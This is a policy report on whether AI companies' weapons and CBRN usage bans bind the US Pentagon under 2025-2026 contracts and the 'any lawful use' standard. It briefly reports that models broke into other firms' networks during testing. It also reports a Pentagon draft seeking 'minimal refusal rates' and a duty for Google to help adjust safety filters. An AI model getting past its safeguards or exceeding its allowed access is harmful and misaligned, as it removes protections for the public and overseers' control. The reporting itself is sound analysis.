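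Muse Glimmer's license has no weapons ban, so the case for releasing it depends on what the model can do. Meta trained it to refuse harmful requests and rated its chemical and biological risk as "moderate or lower". It scored below Kimi K3, a larger Chinese open-weight model, on each of six tests of scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Meta concluded that Muse Glimmer was unlikely to give anyone a materially new way to cause harm.

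That argument would be harder to make for a stronger model. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reported that Meta also planned an open version of Muse Spark 1.2, part of the more capable family from which Meta derived Muse Glimmer. If Meta releases it under the same license, no one, including governments, will need an exception to use it for weapons work, and only the law will forbid the worst of those uses.

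## What did OpenAI for Government and the four Pentagon contracts of 2025 agree?

Meta gave up most of its control over Llama when it published the model, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI could still negotiate how the Pentagon used theirs. In June and July 2025, each of the four received an agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototypes of AI tools for the US military. OpenAI announced that its usage policies would apply to the work, but it is still unclear whether the agreements require this. The government has since released more than 400 pages of contract documents because of a lawsuit, but it blacked out much of the text.

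### OpenAI for Government

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government on June 16, 2025, as a single program for federal, state and local agencies (OpenAI, 2025). It brought together the company's existing work with the national laboratories, the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Treasury. Agencies could use OpenAI's most capable models in secure environments, get hands-on support and learn about upcoming products early. OpenAI also offered custom models for national security "on a limited basis", but did not explain how they would differ from its ordinary ones.

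The program's first new partner was the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). OpenAI described the project as a way to improve administrative operations. Its examples were helping service members and their families get health care, making data on military programs and purchases easier to examine, and supporting "proactive cyber defense". It added, "All use cases must be consistent with OpenAI's usage policies and guidelines."

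That sentence ends a paragraph about the Pentagon, so it covers at least the Pentagon project and may cover the whole program. It is a clear public commitment, but OpenAI made it in a blog post, which does not show what the Pentagon accepted in the contract.

OpenAI has kept the same default for its ordinary government products. On its current page for agencies, it offers to extend AI to more sensitive work "subject to our usage policies". The default affects many people, since more than one million government employees already had access to ChatGPT when OpenAI announced a new federal purchasing agreement in 2026.

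The American Bazaar (2025) reported that, when the program began, OpenAI's policies banned using its services to "develop or use weapons" or to "injure others or destroy property". They had also banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when OpenAI removed those words. The Pentagon could therefore be a customer, but it would still break the rules if it used the services for weapons. The weapons ban's general wording plainly covered CBRN weapons, though it did not name them.

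### The wording of October 2025

Four months into the Pentagon project, OpenAI replaced its policies with a single set for all its products, effective October 29, 2025. The weapons rule already had its current wording, which bans "weapons development, procurement, or use" and explicitly covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons. A separate rule prohibited use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". The policies also barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including national security, without human review.

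Only the national security rule mentioned approval. An agency with OpenAI's approval could use ChatGPT for intelligence work, but nothing in the policy suggested that this approval also lifted the weapons ban. OpenAI added the general clause that lets it grant partners case-by-case exceptions to other restrictions more than a year later, in November 2026. It could still have agreed to an exception in a contract before then, but the public policy did not mention that possibility.

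Read literally, the October policy's ban on weapons "procurement" conflicts with OpenAI's offer to help the Pentagon examine data about its purchases, since much of what the Pentagon buys is weapons. For example, an official might ask ChatGPT which of two missile programs is further behind schedule, in order to decide which to fund. Even if OpenAI had approved the official's office as a national security customer, the official would be using the model to procure weapons. OpenAI may have meant the word to cover only private or illegal buyers, or it may have given the Pentagon different terms. Either way, the public policy was a poor guide to what the Pentagon could do.

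It is also unclear whether the new wording applied to the Pentagon. A contract can adopt a company's policy either as it stands at signing or as the company later changes it. If the June agreement adopted the policy as it stood at signing, the Pentagon was still bound by the older, shorter weapons ban.

### Four prototype agreements

The Department of Defense announced OpenAI's award in *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) and the other three in *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025). The descriptions are nearly identical. Each company was to develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for critical national security challenges in "warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means running the organization itself. xAI's name does not appear in the July notice because it contracted through a company called AIQ Phase LLC.

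All four awards are "other transaction agreements", which Congress exempted from most federal procurement rules so that agencies could buy research and prototypes more easily. An AI company's usage policy normally becomes binding as part of its standard terms, which are usually the starting point when an agency buys ordinary commercial software. The two sides of a prototype agreement have more freedom to write their own terms, so one can't assume that these four agreements include the policy.

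The $200 million was a ceiling. The Pentagon initially committed $1,999,998 to each company, about 1 percent of that amount, and expected the work to finish by July 2026. But Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years, and according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts, the end date of OpenAI's agreement moved from June 2026 to June 2027. OpenAI's agreement may therefore still be in force, along with any usage terms it contains.

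The CDAO (2025) said when it announced the July awards that it wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a multi-step task with some independence. Doug Matty, who headed the office, said that the Pentagon would use commercial AI in its "warfighting domain" as well as in intelligence and business systems. The office also hoped that the companies would better understand national security needs.

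OpenAI's description a month earlier had been much milder. Someone who read only its post would have expected a project about paperwork, health care and network security. The American Bazaar noticed that the word "warfighting" was in the Pentagon's notice but missing from OpenAI's post. Both accounts can be accurate, since OpenAI gave only examples and cyber defense is not purely administrative. Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security work, told reporters that the CDAO was creating a framework for using the company's expertise to develop and test solutions for the Pentagon, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

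The Pentagon also had other ways to get the models. The CDAO was already giving military commands access to several companies' models through an Army workspace run on software from Ask Sage and larger data platforms such as the Maven Smart System. A user on one of those platforms might be under the platform's terms and never see the prototype agreement, so the same model could come with different restrictions in two offices of the same department.

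### What Anthropic, Google and xAI told the public

Anthropic planned to build prototypes and fine-tune them on Pentagon data, and to work with defense experts on how adversaries might misuse AI. It listed "strict usage policies" among the reasons Claude was suitable for sensitive work, which suggests that some policy would apply, but it did not specify which one. The phrase may not refer to the public Usage Policy, because Anthropic had already created separate terms for some government customers.

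Anthropic's announcement also mentioned research on nuclear deterrence, but in reference to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which was expanding its use of Claude under a different arrangement. The mention does not show that the Pentagon agreement covered nuclear work.

Google did not mention usage limits. In *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, Kelly (2025), who ran Google's federal business, called its products "responsible" and listed what the Pentagon might use: Google's specialized AI chips, its Agentspace software for building AI agents, and its US data centers. Earlier that year, Google had dropped a pledge not to use AI for weapons or for certain kinds of surveillance. Its public policy for generative AI did not mention weapons, so including that policy in the agreement would not have added an express CBRN ban.

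xAI announced its award together with a new program, xAI for Government, also known as Grok for Government. xAI (2025) offered agencies its newest model, Grok 4, as well as custom models for national security and "critical science applications". It promised engineers with security clearances and expected to make its models available on classified systems soon. The announcement contains no restrictions on use.

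xAI did, however, publish contract terms for other federal customers. Any agency could order its products through the General Services Administration's schedule, a list of goods and services with terms agreed in advance. xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement*, dated June 2025, governs those orders and requires customers to comply with the company's acceptable use policy, which is attached as an exhibit. At least in its 2026 version, that policy includes the ban on biological and chemical weapons.

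The agreement also addresses several questions that remain open for the Pentagon. xAI can update the attached policy only in ways that are not "material", so it cannot add an important new ban on its own. An order form can override the main agreement if it does so expressly, so an agency could negotiate an exception. xAI can temporarily suspend a customer it suspects of misuse or illegal activity, but if this leads to a formal dispute with the US government, xAI must keep performing the contract until the dispute is resolved.

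This shows that xAI was willing to sell to the government with its ordinary weapons ban in place, and that federal purchasing officials had a standard way to accept such a ban. We can't infer from it what the Pentagon agreed to in its own prototype agreement with xAI.

### What the released documents show

The Intercept, a news organization, sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes the documents the government released, including the original agreements and later amendments. The contracts' stated purpose is to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". This wording is much closer to the Pentagon's public description than to OpenAI's.

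All four agreements include a section on sharing information. The companies could receive data sets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on operations and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return, they would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief officials on how well their models performed and what future models might do. Google would also tell the Pentagon how adversaries used AI and lead seminars on deploying AI responsibly. Some of these exchanges would be classified.

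This arrangement gave the companies some knowledge of what their customer wanted to do. A company that has been briefed on a planned use can more easily object to it, or write a sensible exception for it, than one that only sells accounts. But the company would still need monitoring to know what an analyst later types into the model.

Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would also join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, where participants discuss how to respond to a simulated crisis. The companies would provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", or predictions of the dangers that future models might create. The reason given in the contracts is that AI companies have a clear view of what is coming next and can help the Pentagon avoid "strategic surprise".

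These exercises are the part of the agreements most likely to have involved CBRN weapons, although The Intercept does not report that any did. AI companies regard help with biological and chemical weapons as one of the main dangers of advanced models, so a serious forecast would probably discuss it. Experts might work out which steps in making a pathogen a future model could explain to a terrorist group. A ban on developing weapons would not clearly prohibit this defensive work, even though a detailed answer could also help an attacker.

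In another passage common to all four agreements, the Pentagon hoped for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" to deal with problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". The Intercept quotes no definition of "autonomous systems", which could mean armed drones, unarmed vehicles or software that defends a network without waiting for a human.

Later versions of the contracts added more deliverables, the items a company must produce to be paid. The government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. One amendment is partly readable. It dates from February 27, 2026, when OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks, and it provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military. The Pentagon can send them to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US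 operations.

The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, but the Pentagon and OpenAI later said that the paperwork seeking models with "minimal refusal rates" was a draft released by mistake, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). None of the released documents was marked as a draft. If one was a draft, others may be too, although neither side has disputed the passages on information sharing, exercises or autonomous systems.

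### Did the usage policies bind the Pentagon?

The contract language that The Intercept quotes doesn't incorporate any company's usage policy or mention CBRN weapons. This is weak evidence about the contracts as a whole. A clause that does either could be redacted, in a passage the reporters didn't quote, or in a separate document, or it may not exist.

Evidence from outside the contracts is uneven.

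| Company | Evidence that its usage policy applied to the Pentagon in 2025 | CBRN weapons in its public policy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It announced that all uses had to comply with its policies | Named from October 2025; a general weapons ban applied before that |
| Anthropic | It cited "strict usage policies", and a court later found that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted a special policy | Named from September 2025; a general weapons ban applied before that |
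| Google | None in its announcement | Not named, and neither are weapons in general |
| xAI | None for the prototype agreement, but its terms for other federal orders include the policy | Biological and chemical weapons named in the 2026 version |

The dates in the table matter for any agreement that adopted a policy as it stood at signing. In the summer of 2025, the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not yet name CBRN weapons. This may not have seemed important at the time, because the announced projects concerned administration, intelligence, cybersecurity and military planning, and none of the companies had advertised help with designing weapons.

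Anthropic's case is the best documented, but the court's finding concerned the policy that Palantir and other partners accepted for Claude. It does not establish that the prototype agreement contained the same terms. That fall, the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes, which suggests that it considered itself bound by some restrictions, though the request does not show which agreement contained them.

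For the other three companies, the redactions hide what the added deliverables were, whether any involved weapons, and whether a company had to approve each new use. Outsiders also cannot compare how the four companies' terms changed when the work moved to classified networks. When The Intercept published its account, it had received a classified-network contract only for OpenAI and was waiting for the equivalent documents from the others.

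### The critics and OpenAI's answer

Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge research fellow who studies AI in military conflict, told The Intercept that the contracts cast doubt on the limits the companies claim to have set. She pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic spoke in 2026 of firm red lines on autonomous weapons, long after they had signed contracts to build "autonomous systems". She also said their engineers were working closely with the military on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing".

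Goodfriend is right that the companies were more deeply involved than their announcements suggested. OpenAI's post about health care and purchasing data did not mention tabletop exercises or work on autonomous systems. The charge of inconsistency is less certain. A company can help with an autonomous supply vehicle and still refuse to let its model choose targets, and the quoted passages do not mention targeting or killing. The redacted text may cover those activities, but the released documents don't show whether it does.

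Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected mainly to the risk forecasting. She argued that AI companies have offered little evidence for their forecasts and have favored risks that serve their own interests, such as an arms race or speculative threats to human survival. Khlaaf also questioned whether companies whose models had recently broken into other firms' networks during testing were fit to help build safeguards. She wanted independent experts to assess the risks instead.

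Her point about conflicts of interest is strong, because a company that reports a serious danger in its next model may lose a sale. But the company can test a model before its release, which outside experts often cannot do, so the Pentagon could reasonably want both kinds of advice. The Intercept mentions no requirement for an independent check on the companies' forecasts, though one might be redacted.

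Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology made a narrower demand, saying that the public deserves to know how the Pentagon uses these models and "under what constraints". Publishing the usage terms would partly meet this demand, and would probably reveal less about military operations than publishing the deliverables.

Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment on the documents. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said in a statement that the company's tools support legitimate national security work, including cyber defense, and refuse uses that cross its public red lines. He said the signed agreement reflects those red lines. They are the three limits OpenAI announced for its 2026 agreement, on surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated decisions. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT.

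Evans did not mention OpenAI's June 2025 promise that every use would comply with its usage policies, which prohibited developing any weapon. The promise may still hold alongside the three newer limits, but OpenAI did not use it to answer its critics.

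## How did "any lawful use" replace lists of forbidden uses?

The 2025 agreements left it unclear whether the companies' usage policies bound the Pentagon. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to settle the matter by ordering "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. By May, eight companies had agreed to put their technology on classified networks for lawful use. Little of what they signed is public. OpenAI published several passages of its contract and the press described Google's, but almost nothing is known about xAI's except that it accepted the lawful-use standard.

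### The January memorandum

Hegseth gave the order in one sentence of a six-page memorandum dated January 9, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). Most of the memorandum is about adopting AI quickly. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the chance that a model does not behave as intended.

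In a passage about what "responsible AI" should mean at the Pentagon, Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any department contract for AI services.

The Pentagon had already demanded that Anthropic accept "any lawful use" in the fall of 2025, and Hegseth's memorandum extended the demand to every supplier. It made no exceptions, even for CBRN weapons. Hegseth also did not specify who decides whether a disputed use is lawful. In practice, the Pentagon's lawyers would decide first, and the memorandum gives the supplier no part in that decision.

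### xAI and OpenAI sign

xAI was the first to accept the new standard for classified work. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported on February 23 that a defense official had confirmed the agreement and that xAI had accepted "all lawful use". Until then, Claude had been the only model on the systems where the military does its most sensitive intelligence work, weapons development and battlefield operations. The new clause therefore applied in the place where a ban on weapons work would matter most.

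xAI did not respond to Axios, and its contract is not public. Its acceptable use policy bans biological and chemical weapons, but nobody outside the deal can tell whether that policy is part of the agreement. If xAI accepted "all lawful use" without exclusions, the ban would now forbid the Pentagon only what the law forbids anyway.

Administration officials insisted that Google and OpenAI would have to accept the same standard. *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told Axios that classified work "would require us to agree to a new or modified agreement". On February 23, one source still described the two sides as "not close". OpenAI signed four days later, on the day Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic expired. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed", The Intercept reported.

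### What OpenAI's contract permits

The day after signing, OpenAI published the main passages on permitted use in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and added two more sentences on March 2. The first passage allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". The use must also be consistent with operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The published text does not identify these protocols, which could be the Pentagon's, OpenAI's or both.

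The limits follow. OpenAI announced them as three red lines, but the contract wording is narrower.

| Limit as OpenAI announced it | Published contract wording |
|---|---|
| No directing of autonomous weapons systems | The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | The system will not take over high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval "under the same authorities" |
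| No mass domestic surveillance | February 28: no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities" |
| The same limit, as amended | March 2: no intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including with purchased personal data |

The published wording stops the model from directing a weapon only where a rule requires human control of that weapon. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Hegseth in July that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The limit therefore depends mostly on Pentagon policy. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Warren asked how the department decides what is appropriate.

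OpenAI's contract also cites this directive's requirement that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems undergo rigorous testing before deployment. This testing is a real safeguard, but the Pentagon's own rules already required it.

The limit on high-stakes decisions works the same way. OpenAI gave a "social credit" system as an example of what it wanted to rule out. Suppose the Pentagon used ChatGPT to score its employees' loyalty and deny promotion to those with low scores. OpenAI's announced red line would clearly forbid this, but the contract wording would forbid it only if some law, regulation or Pentagon policy required a person to approve each denial.

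The February wording on surveillance requires intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, and with several named statutes and orders. It bans unconstrained monitoring "as consistent with these authorities", which probably means that it bans only monitoring that those laws and orders already prohibit. It also rules out use for domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, and other laws permit it.

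### The amendment on surveillance

Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that these laws still let the government buy information about Americans from data brokers. He argued that using AI to analyze enough of this information could amount to mass surveillance that no law currently restricts.

OpenAI's March amendment forbids deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Suppose a Pentagon office buys the phone locations of a million Americans and asks ChatGPT to list those who attended a protest. Under the February text, the office could argue that the contract allowed this analysis because the purchase was lawful. The March ban is the clearest case of the published contract forbidding something that the law allows.

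The amendment still has gaps. It covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so it may allow an analyst to study a foreign network with a data set that also contains many Americans. Warren asked the Pentagon whether its AI contracts permit this kind of incidental surveillance. The new ban also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", and government lawyers could try to use that phrase to narrow the ban again. That reading would be strained, because the next sentence specifically mentions purchased data.

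OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. This would be an important limit on who can use the model, but it is not in the two sentences OpenAI quoted from the contract. The revised agreement had not been signed as of March 3, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). The contract document that the government later released to The Intercept is dated February 27, so it doesn't show whether the final version has the same wording.

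### Do limits that restate the law add anything?

Apart from the March amendment, OpenAI's published limits mostly forbid what some law or policy already forbids, so critics conclude that they are nearly worthless. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* contrasts them with the bans Anthropic wanted, which would have applied even to lawful surveillance and lawful weapons. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals* reported on a leaked memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's contract "80% safety theater". Amodei was a competitor who had just lost the same business, but his motives don't affect whether the limits repeat existing rules.

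Warren objected more broadly, arguing that any standard allowing all lawful use "leaves the door wide open" to violations of civil liberties and harm to civilians, because the law has not caught up with what AI can do. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had made a similar argument to the Pentagon, telling officials that AI changes what is possible with surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

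Repeating the law in a contract can still be useful. A supplier usually cannot do much when a customer breaks the law, but it may be able to end the contract if the customer has broken that too. OpenAI noted that it could terminate the agreement if the government violated its terms, though the company would first have to learn of the violation.

OpenAI's main reply is that its contract holds the Pentagon to today's standards. According to its announcement, the contract refers to the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would still have to follow those rules when using OpenAI's models even if the government later weakened them. If this is correct, the limits do add to the law, because Congress or the Pentagon could not remove them just by changing the rules.

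The published passages support this only in part. They date one policy, Directive 3000.09 (January 25, 2023), but they cite that version for the testing requirement. The ban on directing autonomous weapons depends on whether "Department policy requires human control", and the passages do not date that policy. The years beside the surveillance statutes, such as 1947 and 1978, are part of the laws' names and would not normally indicate whether later amendments apply. A clause elsewhere in the contract may exclude later changes to all of these rules, but OpenAI did not publish one.

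The difference could soon matter because a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, orders the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, according to Crowell & Moring, a law firm. If an update removed a requirement for human control, OpenAI would presumably argue that the 2023 version still governed its contract. The Pentagon could reply that the contract refers simply to "Department policy", which would then permit the use.

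Hegseth's January memorandum gives another reason for doubt. It created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements not set by statute, which include Pentagon directives, and it listed testing and certification rules among the obstacles to remove. The memorandum does not mention waiving the rules on autonomous weapons, but a safeguard based on internal policy is easier to remove than one based on an act of Congress or a company's own ban.

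Limits that follow the law could also become stricter. If Congress required human control of more weapons, OpenAI's wording would automatically include the new requirement. Congress was far from passing such rules in late April, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

### Does OpenAI's weapons ban still bind the Pentagon?

The published passages do not mention CBRN weapons or OpenAI's usage policies. In June 2025, the company promised that all of the Pentagon's uses would comply with those policies, which ban weapons development. The February contract amended the agreement announced in June, so unchanged terms may still apply. If the original agreement included the policies, those terms could include the CBRN ban.

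The evidence against this is stronger. A ban on "weapons development, procurement, or use" conflicts with letting a military use a model for all lawful purposes, since much of what a military lawfully does involves weapons. Hegseth had also ordered his department to avoid models with usage policies of that kind, and his officials probably wouldn't have demanded an any-lawful-use clause from OpenAI but left a general weapons ban in place. OpenAI had also criticized its competitors for relying mainly on usage policies.

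The general ban therefore probably does not bind the Pentagon in full. Its CBRN part could have survived separately, for example in a redacted section or an unannounced list of catastrophic uses. But OpenAI has not said so, despite several good opportunities, including its September statement to The Intercept.

Without a separate ban, the contract would restrict work on some CBRN weapons more than others, because the law does. The United States has a lawful nuclear arsenal, so "all lawful purposes" would on its face include work on American warheads. Treaties and statutes forbid much of the corresponding work on biological and chemical weapons. The contract would still permit lawful defensive research on pathogens and nerve agents, including some that requires the same knowledge as an attack.

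### Google's terms

On April 28, 2026, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The report relied on one person familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to the version in The Jerusalem Post. The Next Web reported that Google had confirmed the deal, and a source told Axios that it allowed "all lawful use". These accounts support the main point, but the detailed terms are less certain.

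According to The Information, the contract names two purposes that the system is not meant to serve and "should not be used for": mass surveillance within the United States, and autonomous weapons (target selection included) "without appropriate human oversight and control". The contract also specified that it gave no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". According to the court, Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

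Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, argued that "should not be used for" means only that such use is unwelcome, so the Pentagon would not breach the contract by using the AI that way. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* also cited Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, who pointed out that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person is involved between the choice of a target and the order to fire. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" that would give the human operator of an AI weapon at least a few seconds to think.

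Google's limits are weak for a different reason than OpenAI's. OpenAI's text is worded as an obligation ("will not", "shall not"), but it mostly covers things that are already restricted. Google's reported text also covers lawful uses, but it may state only a preference. It is also ambiguous about surveillance, because if the phrase about human oversight applies to both halves of the sentence, Google objects only to mass surveillance without human oversight.

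A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the consensus that AI should not be used for either purpose without appropriate human oversight. More than 600 employees had asked Google to refuse all classified work, arguing that the company would have no way of knowing how the military used its models. Neither the reported limits nor the company's statement mentions CBRN weapons, and there is no public evidence that Google asked the Pentagon for a specific promise on them.

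### Permission to change the safeguards

An any-lawful-use clause changes what the Pentagon is allowed to ask for, but the model may still refuse. The Information reported that Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government requests it. This could be the most important term for CBRN weapons. If a filter blocks questions about nerve agents and Google must help loosen it, the Pentagon may be able to get an answer whenever it chooses to ask.

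The report does not specify which filters the duty covers or whether Google can refuse a particular change. Some adjustments would be harmless and even necessary, since a model that blocks every discussion of explosives is of little use to a bomb-disposal team. But no reported exception protects the filters for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons from adjustment.

OpenAI says publicly that it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards and will not supply models with the "guardrails off". The Pentagon had wanted fewer restrictions. A contract document that The Intercept obtained says OpenAI would deliver "OpenAI Mission Models", designed for national security and with "minimal refusal rates".

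Both sides call this document a draft. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had rejected the language and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation within hours. A separate paper shows that on February 6 OpenAI and the government both signed an agreement to an expanded version of the contract with the same number, "P00003". The February 27 contract has a section under the same heading as the disputed passage, but the government blacked out the section's entire text.

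OpenAI's denial may well be accurate, because parties often exchange drafts with terms that one of them later strikes out. But the denial covers only a contractual duty to supply models with "minimal refusal rates", so OpenAI could supply a model trained to refuse less than the public one without contradicting it. The draft, though disputed, is still good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted from its suppliers.

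### The agreements with eight companies

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the purpose as "lawful operational use" and lists no restrictions. Oracle (2026) used the phrase "lawful use" in its own announcement.

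The Decoder presumed that the other seven companies had accepted the same terms as OpenAI. This is plausible because OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company, but the reported differences between OpenAI's and Google's contracts make it less likely. The eight companies also supply different things. Nvidia is best known for chips, and Reflection had not yet publicly released a model. Amazon and Microsoft run clouds that host other companies' models, and their agreements do not show what the makers of those models have accepted.

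Anthropic was missing from the list because it had refused to drop two restrictions. The Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk. In September, a month after the California court ruled in Anthropic's favor, the company lost a legal challenge to the designation (Croxton 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

In her letter of July 6, Warren asked for the eight companies' full contracts. She also asked whether the terms were identical, whether any company had received an offer that Anthropic had not, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February. She complained that despite earlier requests from Congress, the Pentagon had disclosed nothing about the substance of the contracts beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". Warren therefore knew little more about any CBRN restrictions than the public did.

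### After the July deadline

Hegseth's 180 days ended two days after Warren's letter, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a standard clause by then. Lawyers writing on LexBlog about the January memorandum had noted that the new language was "not yet publicly released". The department may have written the clause into contracts without publishing it, or negotiated different wording with each company, as the phrases "all lawful purposes" and "any lawful government purpose" suggest. Either way, Hegseth had most of what he wanted from the largest AI suppliers by May.

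The models covered by these contracts have since become available to more users. At the end of August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, which already offered Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the platform serves more than three million service members, employees and contractors, and that both models were cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. OpenAI's version is meant for document-heavy work such as planning, logistics and administration. People doing this work will rarely notice whether the contract permits every lawful use or only listed tasks.

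The contract records released in September include OpenAI's February 27 amendment, which has a section called "System Oversight" that the government redacted entirely. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, so the comparison is incomplete.

In October the Pentagon's contracting policy office sent its acquisition leaders guidance on buying AI. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), the guidance was meant to support President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Those directives correspond to the other demand in Hegseth's passage on responsible AI, that the department avoid models with ideological "tuning". The federal government can also put pressure on suppliers through NSPM-11, which requires national security agencies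 to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies.

Civilian agencies now have their own standard AI clause. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the General Services Administration issued it around October 1 as a "deviation", a departure from normal purchasing rules that officials can use in new contracts before a formal regulation is ready. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to parts of the draft in August, including its "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

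Like Hegseth's order, the civilian clause replaces separate negotiations with standard language, and the draft reflected his concern about political bias. But it is not an any-lawful-use clause, because a civilian agency could adopt the government's rules on bias and still accept a company's weapons ban. The ban would not affect most offices, since they do no weapons work.

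## Can a company keep a restriction the Pentagon wants removed?

Anthropic is the only one of the Pentagon's main AI suppliers known to have refused the any-lawful-use clause. It offered to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In response, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that bars a supplier from certain government systems on national-security grounds. Anthropic challenged the designation in two federal courts and won in one but lost in the other. By the time the second court ruled, the Pentagon had moved most of its classified AI work to other companies' models.

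### What Anthropic offered to give up

The dispute grew out of a plan to use Claude more widely. In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it would have to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

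From December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated by email and exchanged draft contract language. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found that Anthropic agreed to eliminate most of its restrictions. She did not list them, and her account of the negotiations does not mention CBRN weapons.

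Lin's wording suggests that Anthropic was willing to give up its CBRN ban as a contract term, but she was summarizing months of bargaining in a sentence, and a CBRN clause could have stayed in the drafts because neither side objected to it. The drafts are the best place to check. The government filed its record of the decision, including emails between Amodei and Michael, on the court's public docket, so the answer may be there even though it isn't in Lin's order.

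Anthropic's offer never took effect because the two sides did not sign a new contract. The older policy that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted, including any CBRN ban it contained, therefore presumably still applied wherever the military kept using Claude.

Anthropic also showed some flexibility on the two restrictions it kept. According to Michael, its leaders said at a meeting on December 4 that the Pentagon could get an exception to one of them by calling the company in real time. This case-by-case approval might have required a commander to call in the middle of an operation. Michael later cited the proposal as evidence that Anthropic wanted a role in military decisions.

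### Reliability and the "veto"

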